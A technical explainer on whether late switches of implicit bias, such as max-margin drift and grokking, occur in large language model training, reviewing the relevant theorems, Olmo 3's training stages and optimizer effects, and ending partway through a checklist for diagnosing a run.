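# Whether late switches of implicit bias occur in large-scale language model training

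## The question and the background it needs

A neural network learns by gradient descent. A program measures the network's error on some examples (the loss) and shifts each of the network's adjustable numbers (its weights) slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Many settings of the weights usually fit the examples equally well, and the training algorithm's tendency to reach some of them rather than others is its implicit bias. Mathematicians have proved that one bias can govern early training and another late training, so that a network settles on one solution and moves to another long afterwards, even though the data and the objective stay the same. Such a move is a late switch. The question is whether late switches occur when developers train large language models.

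The proofs do not settle this, because the training they describe is very different from that of a language model. In the proofs, a network trains on a small, fixed dataset until it fits every example, which is known as interpolation, and then keeps training for much longer with the loss close to zero. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) point out in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* that experiments on late generalization mostly train small models for hundreds to thousands of passes over synthetic data, whereas a language model usually makes about one pass, or epoch, over a huge body of web text. The language model's loss also stays well above zero to the end of training because of the nature of the text.

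### Next-token prediction and the loss floor

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Only differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. The cross-entropy loss on a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 costs nothing, one half costs 0.69 and one hundredth costs 4.6 (the unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat).

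Suppose only two tokens can follow a certain phrase, and writers choose the first one 90% of the time. The best prediction gives the first token a probability of 0.9, which requires a gap of about 2.2 between the two logits, and the average loss is 0.33 nats. Widening the gap to 5 pushes that probability close to 1 but raises the average loss to 0.51, because the loss is so high when the second token appears. If the first token *always* followed, the loss for a gap $g$ would be $\log(1+e^{-g})$, which keeps falling as the gap widens and approaches zero only as $g$ goes to infinity. Much of what follows depends on whether the best gap is finite.

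The loss floor is the unavoidable part of the loss, which is the entropy of the next token given the preceding text, averaged over all text. A model's expected loss equals this floor plus an excess that measures how far its probabilities are from the true ones. More parameters and data shrink only the excess. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, estimated the floor for recent web text by extrapolating the losses of several model families to infinite size. Their best fit is 0.317 nats per byte, with a plausible range from 0.260 to 0.334, all well above zero. They capped the range at 0.334 because a model had already achieved that loss. Any such estimate depends on the fitted curve because, as *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) explains, the floor cannot be determined from a loss value alone.

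The floor applies to text the model has not memorized. In a finite corpus, a long passage typically occurs once, so exactly one token follows it, and a big enough network trained on the corpus repeatedly can memorize that token. Its loss on the corpus can then fall below the floor, in principle to zero. Training for only a single pass mostly prevents this. The floor is also an average over tokens. Some tokens, such as the last word of a stock phrase, are almost certain even in text the model has not seen before, and for them the best gap is very large.

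### Two lines through the same points

Two crosses sit at (2, 1) and (2, −1) on a graph, and two circles at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). A vertical line through the origin classifies all four points correctly, and so does the same line tilted by 37 degrees about the origin. The vertical line is 2 units from every point, but the tilted line comes within 1 unit of two of them.

The margin of an example is how far the score of the correct answer exceeds that of its closest rival. Multiplying all the weights by ten multiplies every margin by ten and leaves the line exactly where it was, so a fair comparison divides the margin by the size of the weights. For a straight line this normalized margin is simply the distance from the line to the nearest point. (Deeper networks need a higher power of the weight norm, the overall length of the list of weights.)

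Either line can bring the cross-entropy loss arbitrarily close to zero, given large enough weights. Yet *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that gradient descent turns towards the line with the largest normalized margin, although the objective has no explicit term for the margin. Once the classifier gets every point right, each point's influence on the next step shrinks exponentially with its margin, so the points nearest the line soon dominate. In the four-point example, the points nearest the tilted line are the cross at (2, −1) and the circle at (−2, 1). Both push the weights in the direction (2, −1), which undoes the tilt.

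This slow turning after all the examples are fitted is the max-margin drift. The loss may have to become exponentially small before the line is near its final position. The drift depends on the algorithm as well as the data. Soudry and colleagues stress that replacing plain gradient descent with an adaptive method such as Adam, a variant of which is standard for language models, changes the implicit bias.

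### Weight decay, kernels and features

The drift depends on weights that can grow without limit, and most large training runs prevent that. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so that the update becomes

$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

with learning rate $\eta$, decay strength $\lambda$ and loss $L$. If the gradient were zero, the weights would shrink by a factor of $e$ in about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, which is the decay timescale. With a gradient present, growth and shrinkage can balance at some finite size.

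The effect of weight decay in practice seems to depend on how often the data repeat. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, found that in nearly one-epoch training of language models, weight decay acted through the effective learning rate (the learning rate relative to the size of the weights), not by reducing overfitting. When the data repeat many times, overfitting becomes a danger and weight decay matters in another way. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that an ordinary language model trained for 96 epochs on one billion tokens had a much worse validation loss without weight decay.

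A late switch can also run through the features, the internal quantities that a network computes from its input. Close to its starting weights $w_0$, a network $f$ behaves like its linear approximation,

$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; w_0) + \nabla_w f(x; w_0)\cdot(w - w_0).$$

In this approximation, the entries of the gradient $\nabla_w f(x; w_0)$ are fixed features of the input $x$, and training changes only how much each feature counts. The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of these gradients for two inputs, and it measures how similar the inputs are to the network. In the lazy regime, the approximation holds, and the network predicts much as a classical kernel method does, by comparing a new input with the training examples using a fixed measure of similarity. In the rich regime, the weights move far enough to change the features, and the kernel changes with them. A network that starts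 in the lazy regime can fit its training set with its initial features and only later learn better ones.

### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) made late changes of this sort famous in *Grokking*. They trained a transformer (the architecture behind language models) with about 400,000 parameters on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely moved for 100,000 steps, then rose to nearly perfect by about one million. This run used no weight decay, to show how late generalization can begin. In the other experiments, adding weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed to generalize, compared with most alternatives. Delayed generalization after a network has fitted its training set is now called grokking.

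Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the delay as a kernel-like fit followed by late feature learning. In their account, the delay occurs only if the dataset is large enough for the network to generalize eventually, but not so large that training and test loss fall together. This condition bears directly on language models. Power and colleagues also found in experiments that the two curves tracked each other more closely as the dataset grew.

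Grokking is a pattern in the training and test accuracy curves, and a late switch of implicit bias is one possible cause of it. A late switch can also make the network worse. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) constructs examples of "misgrokking", in which a network reaches perfect test accuracy early and loses much of it when the late bias takes over. A search for late improvements alone would miss these cases.

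### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in several stages, and the conditions for a late switch differ from stage to stage. Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage.

Pretraining minimizes the next-token loss on a large corpus and takes most of the training time. For the larger Olmo 3 model, it took about 47 of 56 days, including two shorter follow-on phases. The main phase covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The best web text could appear up to seven times, so "one epoch" is approximate. The training signal persists at the loss floor. In the example with the 90% token, the best model gets a push of 0.1 towards the common token nine times out of ten and a push of 0.9 away from it once in ten. These pushes cancel on average, but each step still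 moves the weights.

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token loss but replaces web text with example answers to prompts. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 was trained on about 2.3 million such answers. Its developers stopped after two passes to avoid overfitting. Because fine-tuning repeats the same answers, the training signal can fade towards zero, but only once the model assigns a probability close to 1 to each token of each answer.

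Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Olmo 3 used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. The loss is a logistic function of the gap between the two. For a pair with a fixed label, widening the gap always lowers the loss, but the training signal fades as the gap widens. This stage most resembles the crosses and circles, but the Olmo team made only one pass over its pairs and found that stopping early was important for good results.

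In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several answers to a prompt, an automatic check scores each one, and training raises the probability of those that scored above the rest of their group. The objective is the expected reward. Prompts can repeat (Olmo 3 drew on roughly 100,000), but the answers change as the model changes. If all the answers in a group receive the same reward, the group contributes no gradient, and the Olmo team's software discards it. A prompt therefore provides no training signal when the model always succeeds or always fails on it.

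### What counts as a late switch

A late change in behaviour counts as a late switch only if the network had already fitted the relevant examples and the change comes from the training process itself, with the data and the objective unchanged. Large late changes with other causes are common in language model training.

New data is the most obvious cause of a sudden change in performance. After pretraining, Olmo 3 went through "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and questions with answers. In one preparatory test, a short run on 10 billion tokens, half of them mathematical, raised the score on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, by 38.2 points. On a chart of the whole run, that gain would look like a sudden transition, but it came from the change in data.

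The learning rate also fell during that test, which is another cause to rule out. With large steps the weights keep jumping around a region of low loss, and smaller steps let them settle. Ettinger and colleagues note that the learning rate affects a model's measured quality so strongly that a half-finished run is hard to judge. For their larger model, they averaged the weights of four checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, to get a better estimate. Averaging involves no further training, which suggests that some of the gain from lowering the learning rate comes from cancelling noise. But D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture, from experiments on image classifiers, that the learning rate and weight decay together set the strength of an implicit bias, in which case lowering the learning rate could change the bias as well as the noise. Even then, the schedule would be the cause, so a claim of a late switch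 needs a comparison at a constant learning rate.

Ordinary learning of harder material is the most difficult alternative to rule out. A skill may appear late because the model needed that long to see enough examples of it. The loss on those examples should then fall as the skill appears, whereas in a late switch it is already flat. An average over trillions of tokens can easily hide a fall in a small part of them, so a flat overall loss curve is weak evidence for a late switch. Li and colleagues therefore followed individual training samples in OLMoE, an open language model, and report that benchmark scores jumped well after the loss on matched samples had levelled off. Tracking individual samples is the right approach, but the model kept training on new text throughout that run, and the later text could have taught it what the benchmarks test.

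## What the theorems prove and what they assume

Theorems about late switches come from two lines of research, one on max-margin drift and one on networks that leave the lazy regime. Lyu and colleagues combined them, and their theorem is the clearest proof that a sudden late switch can happen.

### Max-margin drift in a linear classifier

Soudry and colleagues consider a linear classifier with weights $w$ and a fixed training set, all of which gradient descent uses at every step. Their theorem requires separable data, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every example correctly. It also requires a loss that falls off exponentially as the margin grows, as the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$ does for a margin $m$, and a learning rate small enough for stable training. The starting weights can be anything. After $t$ steps the weights are then

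$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t).$$

Here $\hat w$ is the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1, and it points in the max-margin direction. The remainder $\rho(t)$ includes the influence of the starting weights and stays bounded for almost every dataset.

The margin grows logarithmically because each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. Roughly, $dm/dt = e^{-m}$, which gives $m \approx \log t$, so each extra unit of margin takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before.

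Eventually $\hat w \log t$ becomes much larger than $\rho(t)$, and the direction of the weights approaches the max-margin direction with an error that shrinks like $1/\log t$. This is so slow that going from a million steps to a trillion only halves the error, because $\log t$ doubles from 13.8 to 27.6. Over the same steps, the training loss falls like $1/t$, so it drops by a factor of a million.

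The four points from the previous section illustrate this. Suppose the training set contains a hundred copies each of the cross at (2, 1) and the circle at (−2, −1), but only one cross at (2, −1) and one circle at (−2, 1). The max-margin line is still vertical, because the copies do not change which points are nearest. During training, however, a hundred identical examples contribute a hundred times the gradient of one, so the line tilts. The tangent of the tilt approaches $\log 100/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With an exponential loss and weights that start at zero, the tilt is about 17 degrees at $t = 10^6$ and still 9.5 degrees at $t = 10^{12}$. It falls below 1 degree at around $t = 10^{115}$. So at any realistic training time, the classifier still depends on how often each example occurs, while the max-margin solution does not.

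Some of the conditions can be relaxed. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression at the Edge of Stability* (2023) extends the result for logistic loss to any constant learning rate, including rates so large that the loss oscillates on its way down. Soudry and colleagues also prove a version for cross-entropy with many classes, and in their experiments neither momentum nor random mini-batches changed the final direction. But the result depends on the loss having an exponential tail. With losses that fall off only polynomially, gradient descent does not reach the max-margin direction.

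The same paper looks for the drift in a convolutional network trained for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, the weight norm rose from 20.3 to 27.5, and the error rate on validation images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%. This small, gradual gain fits the theory but is nothing like the jump in grokking. The validation *loss* meanwhile rose from 0.77 to 1.18, which on its own would suggest that the network was getting worse. It rose because the network becomes more confident in all its predictions as the weights grow, including the wrong ones, and the loss on those grows like $\log t$.

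### Margins in deep networks

In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) extended the theorem to many deep networks. A network is homogeneous of order $L$ if multiplying all its weights by any positive $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$. Fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU activations (which replace negative numbers with zero) are homogeneous if they have no bias terms, with $L$ equal to the number of layers. The theorem applies once the training loss falls below a threshold that guarantees 100% training accuracy, even if the loss is not yet near zero.

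From then on, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases. For the exponential loss it is

$$\tilde\gamma = \frac{\log(1/\mathcal{L})}{\|\theta\|^L}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss summed over the examples and $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The proof splits the motion of the weights into growth in length and turning in direction, and arrives at

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\tilde\gamma \;\ge\; L\,\Big\|\frac{d\hat\theta}{dt}\Big\|^2 \Big/ \frac{d}{dt}\log\|\theta\|$$

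with $\hat\theta = \theta/\|\theta\|$ for the direction. The right-hand side is positive whenever the direction changes, so every turn of the weights increases the smoothed margin.

The conclusion is weaker than in the linear case. The direction of the weights converges to a KKT point, where the first-order conditions for the largest margin hold. Any such point has the largest margin if the classifier is linear, but a deep network can have many such points, some with smaller margins than others. Lyu and Li also prove that any such limit is a max-margin solution for the neural tangent kernel of the *final* network. The late solution therefore has the largest margin possible with the features the network has learned, which may be quite different from the ones it started with.

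Depth slows the growth of the weights further. In a network with $L$ layers, their norm grows like $(\log t)^{1/L}$, so with ten layers, doubling $\log t$ increases the norm by only 7%. In an experiment on handwritten digits with a constant learning rate, the normalized margin reached about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. With a schedule that raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012, but by then the training loss was below $10^{-800}$.

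Transformers are not homogeneous in this sense. Attention passes products of weights through a softmax, so doubling the weights changes where the model attends as well as the size of its output. Lyu and Li left even networks with ordinary bias terms as an open problem, although the margin also kept growing in the ones they trained.

### Data that no classifier can separate

Text breaks the separability condition, because the same context can precede different tokens. *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) works out what gradient descent does to a linear classifier on arbitrary data. An example belongs to the separable part of the data if some change of the weights raises its margin without lowering any other example's. Any change that raises the margin of one of the remaining examples lowers the margin of another.

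This sorting of the examples also divides the weights into two components. Let $S$ be the span of the non-separable examples' inputs. The component in $S$ converges to a finite optimum $\bar v$. The component orthogonal to $S$ grows like $\log t$ and turns towards the max-margin direction $\bar u$ of the separable examples. Gradient descent therefore ends up following the ray $\bar v + r\bar u$ as $r$ grows without limit, and the loss approaches the minimum loss on the non-separable examples.

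If a toy language model has a separate weight for each of the two cases in the previous section, the logit gap for the phrase with a 90% continuation settles at 2.2, while the gap for the phrase with a certain continuation grows without limit. Max-margin drift can therefore continue in one part of the weight space while another part has settled, even when the loss is well above zero.

Whether the gap for a predictable phrase can grow without limit depends on the features. If the phrase's feature vector is a combination of those of several ambiguous phrases, any change that widens its gap also disturbs theirs, so its best gap is finite too. A real model shares features across many contexts, so predictability alone does not put a token in the separable part. The next-token version of the margin theorem, discussed with single-epoch pretraining, makes this precise. Ji and Telgarsky also assume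 a fixed, finite dataset, weights that start at zero and, for mixed data, a learning rate that falls as the inverse square root of the step count.

### What makes training lazy

A network is lazy when a tiny movement of its weights is enough to fit the data. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, traced this to the scale of the output. For example, suppose a model with a single weight $w$ and output $\alpha(w^2-1)$ starts at $w=1$ and is trained to output 1. If $\alpha = 1$, the weight must move to 1.414, and the model's slope $2\alpha w$, which is its only feature in the sense of the neural tangent kernel, changes by 41%. If $\alpha = 100$, the weight moves only to 1.005 and the slope changes by half a percent.

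For the squared loss, Chizat and colleagues turn this into a criterion. A model $\alpha h$ with starting weights $w_0$ and target outputs $y^*$ is lazy if

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\|\alpha h(w_0)-y^*\|\;\frac{\|D^2h(w_0)\|}{\|Dh(w_0)\|^2} \ll 1$$

where $Dh$ is the derivative of the output with respect to the weights and $D^2h$ is the rate at which that derivative changes. The first two factors measure how far the output has to go relative to the multiplier. The last one measures how quickly the features change along the way.

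A large $\alpha$ makes training lazy, provided the initial output is close to zero. Large initial weights have the same effect in a homogeneous network, because multiplying them by $c$ is equivalent to multiplying $\alpha$ by $c^L$. Training also becomes lazy as the width $m$ of a two-layer network with random initial weights grows, unless the output multiplier shrinks as fast as $1/m$. Depth has its own scaling rules, which matter for pretraining.

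Whether a lazy network stays lazy depends on the loss. Over any fixed training time, a large enough $\alpha$ keeps the network close to its linear approximation. The theorem that covers all times requires a strongly convex loss, meaning one whose upward curvature is at least some fixed positive amount everywhere. Squared loss meets this condition, but cross-entropy doesn't because it flattens out as the margin grows. On separable data, cross-entropy drives the weights towards infinity, and Kumar and colleagues note that this can eventually move a nonlinear network away from its linear approximation. Lazy training with cross-entropy may therefore be temporary, though it could last a very long time.

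Lazy training tends to hurt performance. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks for images performed worse the lazier their training was, and concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of deep learning. Leaving the lazy regime late in training could therefore improve performance.

### Grokking without weight decay

Kumar and colleagues built a minimal example of a network that leaves the lazy regime late. Their two-layer network has to learn the square of a $D$-dimensional input's component along one hidden direction. A parameter $\epsilon$ sets how much of the initial kernel's weight is on quadratic functions. With the kernel fixed, the network would need on the order of $D^2/(2\epsilon)$ examples to generalize, but if it can change its features, around $D$ examples are enough. For $D = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, these numbers are 10,000 and 100, ignoring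 constant factors. If the number of examples is between the two, the network generalizes only if it learns features.

The group trained this network by plain gradient descent on the squared loss, with no weight decay. With a large $\alpha$, the training loss fell early and the test loss much later. Lowering $\alpha$ shortened the delay and eventually removed it. In the limit of infinite $\alpha$, the network never learned the features it needed and its performance stayed poor. Lowering $\alpha$ also removed grokking from a one-layer transformer for modular addition from earlier research.

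They derive three conditions for grokking from this. The network must start in the lazy regime. Its initial kernel must align poorly with the task, as measured by the alignment score $y^\top K_0\, y/(\|K_0\|\,\|y\|^2)$ for labels $y$ and initial kernel matrix $K_0$. The dataset must be of intermediate size, as explained in the previous section. If any of these conditions fails, the network either generalizes at once or never does.

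Weight decay is not on the list. Earlier explanations of grokking relied on the weights shrinking late in training, but in these runs, including one on modular arithmetic, the weight norm rose while the network grokked. This is a convincing counterexample to the claim that grokking requires shrinking weights. The norm may still matter elsewhere, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes its causal link to delayed generalization as unclear. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large initial weights are associated with grokking because they put the network in the lazy regime.

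Under the squared loss, the gradient is zero once a network fits every training example exactly, so without weight decay the weights stop changing. The late feature learning in these experiments must therefore come from a training error that is small but not yet zero, and Kumar and colleagues describe the early fit as imperfect. This makes the example a borderline case between a late switch after fitting and the slow completion of the fit. The distinction is clearer with weight decay, which continues to act at zero training loss. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses the process as a fast phase that ends at the lazy solution and a slower phase that leads to the rich solution.

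The delay depends on a lazy start, so it can be avoided. *Position* (2025) treats grokking as a special case of poor initialization and lists ways to prevent it, such as smaller initial weights, a smaller output multiplier or larger targets. If a developer sets up a network to learn features from the beginning, it doesn't reach the early solution from which it would later switch.

### A switch with a predictable date

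Lyu and colleagues prove when the switch happens under several assumptions. The network is smooth and homogeneous of order $L$. Its initial weights are $\alpha\bar\theta$, where $\alpha$ is large and $\bar\theta$ is a fixed vector for which the network's output is zero. Training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent for very small steps, on the exponential loss plus a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, which is equivalent to weight decay of strength $\lambda$. This $\lambda$ must be small but positive (formally, it shrinks as a negative power of $\alpha$). The training data must be separable using the kernel features at initialization.

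At first, the weights shrink without turning. Weight decay multiplies all of them by the same factor and so leaves their direction alone, which gives

$$\theta(t) \approx \alpha e^{-\lambda t}\,\bar\theta.$$

The loss changes the direction of the weights only slightly, because a very small change is enough to fit the data. Because the network is homogeneous, its output at time $t$ is its output at the rescaled weights $\theta(t)/(\alpha e^{-\lambda t})$, multiplied by $(\alpha e^{-\lambda t})^L$. When this factor is in the thousands or millions, a very small change in direction produces margins of the required size, and the loss then has little further effect. The network is lazy, although its weights may have lost most of their norm. Standard lazy-training theory does not cover this case, because it assumes that the weights barely move.

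Meanwhile the factor keeps shrinking. It reaches 1 when $\alpha e^{-\lambda t} = 1$, that is, at

$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\alpha.$$

From about this time, small changes in the direction of the weights are no longer enough to fit the data. Because weight decay keeps the weights small, the network can keep fitting the data only by moving to a direction with a large normalized margin, which gives large margins even with small weights. The theorem describes the network before and after this time in the limit as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. For any constant $c$ between 0 and 1, the network at time $\frac{1-c}{\lambda}\log\alpha$ classifies exactly like the max-margin classifier on its initial kernel features. At some time between $\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\alpha$ and $\frac{1+c}{\lambda}\log\alpha$, its direction reaches a KKT point of the max-margin problem for the whole network. In a parallel theorem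 for regression with the squared loss, the network goes from the kernel solution to a KKT point of the problem of fitting the data with the smallest weights.

The switch is sharp because the factor shrinks exponentially. For $L=2$ and $\alpha = 10^6$, the critical time is 13.8 units of $1/\lambda$. The factor is 16 ten percent before that time and 0.06 ten percent after it. The network behaves as a kernel classifier for about a dozen units of $1/\lambda$, then crosses over in two or three. Measured in steps, one unit is the decay timescale, so the switch comes after about $\log\alpha$ decay timescales.

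This account also improves on an older one, in which networks generalize only when their weight norm lies in a narrow range. Lyu and colleagues point out that a homogeneous network can represent the same classifiers at every norm. The norm can therefore affect generalization only by changing how training moves the weights.

### The modular-addition run

To test the idea, Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network to add two numbers modulo 97. The training set was 40% of all pairs, the hidden layer had 1,024 units, and the loss was cross-entropy. They used gradient descent on the full training set with a learning rate of 0.002 and weight decay of $10^{-4}$. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, while test accuracy was still close to random guessing. At around ten million steps, test accuracy jumped to 100%.

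The decay timescale in this run is $1/(0.002\times10^{-4})$, or five million steps, so the jump came after roughly two timescales. The formula does not predict exactly when the jump occurs here, because this run used a standard initialization and the theorem is about the limit of very large initial weights. ReLU networks also do not meet the theorem's smoothness condition. But as the theory predicts, the delay grew when the group enlarged the initial weights, by factors up to 100, and when they reduced the weight decay. Too much weight decay eventually destroyed the fit to the training data.

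Without weight decay, the same network still generalized eventually, but the transition was no longer sharp. With nothing shrinking the weights at a fixed rate, only the loss gradient can change their direction, and it becomes exponentially smaller as the margins grow. To observe the transition, the group had to raise the learning rate in inverse proportion to the loss. Test accuracy then rose slowly from near 0% to 100% as the equivalent training time increased from $10^{100}$ to $10^{10{,}000}$. Max-margin drift alone can therefore cause grokking in principle, but too slowly to happen in any real training run.

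Noise can also cause a late switch. Lyu and colleagues discuss a result for a simple network trained with random noise added to its labels. With learning rate $\eta$, the network first settles near a solution that generalizes poorly and stays there for much longer than $1/\eta$ steps. On the scale of $1/\eta^2$ steps, the noise moves it to flatter solutions that fit the training data equally well and, in this example, generalize. This transition is sharp only on a logarithmic time axis.

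### When the late solution is worse

Lyu and colleagues produced both grokking and misgrokking with a "diagonal" network, which computes $\sum_k (u_k^2 - v_k^2)\,x_k$ from weights $u$ and $v$ and so can represent only linear classifiers. The early solution has the largest margin relative to the Euclidean length of its coefficient vector. If the network reaches the best KKT point, the late solution has the largest margin relative to the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. This second criterion favours classifiers that use few inputs.

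In one experiment, the labels depended on 3 of 100,000 input coordinates and the network had 256 training examples. The early solution fitted the training examples but failed on new ones, and the late solution raised test accuracy to 100%. The other experiment used 32 training examples, with a wide gap between the classes along a direction that involved all the coordinates. With the early solution, test accuracy reached 100% along with training accuracy, but much later it fell to nearly 50%, which is chance. Both experiments used the same network and kind of training, so whether the late switch helped depended only on the data.

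### Which margin, under which optimizer

Most of these results measure the size of the weights by their Euclidean length, which suits gradient descent. Developers train language models with other optimizers, and the appropriate measure depends on the optimizer. Suppose the data are a cross at (3, 1) and a circle at (−3, −1), and the size of a classifier's weights is limited to 1. If size means Euclidean length, the weights with the largest margin point in the direction (3, 1). If it means the largest absolute value of any single weight, the best choice is (1, 1). If it means the sum of the absolute values, the best choice is (1, 0), which puts all the weight on the first coordinate, where the points are farther apart.

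A different algorithm leads to each of these. Gradient descent goes to (3, 1). Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, goes to (1, 0), and Soudry and colleagues cite proofs that this holds in general for small enough steps. Adam divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so in this example both weights change by equal amounts, and Adam moves along (1, 1) from a start at zero.

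Soudry and colleagues' only evidence for Adam is a single small experiment, in which Adam classified every training point correctly but had not reached the Euclidean max-margin solution after two million epochs. They also cite a finding that the final direction of AdaGrad, a related method, can depend on the starting point and the step size. A norm alone may therefore not predict an adaptive method's final direction.

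Adam also changes how fast margins grow, so the $1/\log t$ rate cannot be used to predict their growth under Adam. At first, Adam's steps do not shrink with the gradient, and in the example the margin grows in proportion to $t$ instead of $\log t$. Once the gradient is as small as a constant in Adam's denominator, typically $10^{-8}$, the steps shrink with the gradient, as they do in gradient descent. In the example, this happens at a margin of 18 to 20.

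AdamW, the standard variant for language models, adds weight decay as a separate shrinking step. If Adam's part of the update changes each weight by at most about the learning rate $\eta$, then no weight can grow much beyond $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay coefficient, because at that size the decay cancels the largest possible step. For $\lambda = 0.1$, the limit is about 10. This limits the largest single weight, the same measure of size as before, and so stops the margin from growing forever.

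Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, replaces each averaged gradient matrix with one that has the same singular directions but nearly equal singular values. The corresponding measure of size is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. By the same reasoning, Muon should favour large margins relative to spectral norms, and weight decay should limit these norms to about $1/\lambda$. These predictions are inferred from an idealized update that leaves out mini-batch noise, the constant in Adam's denominator and the common use of different optimizers for different parts of a model.

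The switch time in Lyu and colleagues' theorem, $\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\alpha$, does not carry over to AdamW either. Weight decay still shrinks all the weights in proportion, but in the proof their direction stayed fixed because the loss gradient had become small. Under Adam, small gradients still produce full-sized steps, which can change the direction. For an AdamW run, the formula is at best a hint that the decay timescale matters.

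### The conditions side by side

| Condition | Max-margin drift (Soudry and colleagues; Lyu and Li; Ji and Telgarsky) | Late feature learning without weight decay (Kumar and colleagues) | Switch with weight decay (Lyu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | All examples, or drift only in the separable part (proved for linear classifiers) | Not required; training loss is low but not zero when the features change | The initial kernel features must separate the training set |
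| Repeated data | Fixed dataset | Fixed dataset of intermediate size | Fixed dataset, used in full at every step |
| Initialization | Any for separable data and a linear classifier | Lazy, with a kernel that matches the task poorly | Large weights with zero initial output |
| Weight decay | None | None | Small but not zero |
| Time | Error shrinks like 1/log *t* | Longer for a larger output scale | About (log *α*)/*λ*, or log *α* decay timescales |
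| Homogeneity | Required for deep networks | Not required | Required, along with smoothness |

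## Checking a run: could a switch happen, and did one?

The conditions in the table above give a two-part check. Part one tests whether a late switch could happen in a given run, and needs little more than the run's settings and a few loss evaluations. Part two tests whether one did happen, and needs saved checkpoints and usually further training. Because the theorems give only sufficient conditions, a run that fails part one could still switch for a reason nobody has proved, but there would be no theoretical grounds for expecting it.

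### Passes over the data

All the theorems assume that the network trains repeatedly on a fixed dataset, so the first thing to check is how often each example appears. Even one epoch can include a lot of repetition if the dataset contains duplicates. When Ettinger and colleagues prepared the web text for Olmo 3, they had 38.7 billion documents after filtering. Removing extra exact copies eliminated 66% of these, and removing near-duplicates left 9.7 billion. A single pass over the filtered data before deduplication would have shown the model many documents several times.

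The team then deliberately reintroduced some repetition. They set the limit of seven copies for the best web text by experiment, and they avoided repeating any single domain more than about four to seven times. In one of their examples, the top 5% of documents appear seven times and the bottom 40% are left out. The most repeated documents matter more for a late switch than the average number of repeats.

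Some experiments repeat all of their training data. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trains a model with 1.5 billion parameters repeatedly on the same billion tokens. With batches of 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens each, one pass takes only about 3,800 steps.

### Distance from zero loss

In single-epoch training, the loss on the training chart comes from text the model has not trained on yet, so it is in effect a test loss. It does not measure how well the model fits the examples it saw earlier. To measure that, an investigator has to compute the current model's loss on batches from early in the run, with dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) disabled, and compare it with the loss on similar new text. The gap between the two losses measures memorization.

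Lyu and Li's margin theorem guarantees interpolation through a strict condition. With the logistic loss, the total over all examples must be below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Any example the model gets wrong has a loss of at least $\log 2$, so a total below that means it gets every example right. For a fine-tuning set of a million tokens, the average loss would have to be below $7\times10^{-7}$ nats. A model can interpolate at a much higher loss. If it gives every correct token a probability of 0.6, it ranks them all first, with an average loss of 0.51 nats.

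A more practical measure is the share of training tokens for which the correct continuation already ranks first, along with the margin. Breaking this down by kind of token helps because, under Ji and Telgarsky's result, drift can continue in the separable part of the data while the rest has settled. In preference training, the equivalent is the share of pairs the model already orders correctly, and in RLVR it is the share of prompts on which every answer succeeds.

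### Capacity to memorize

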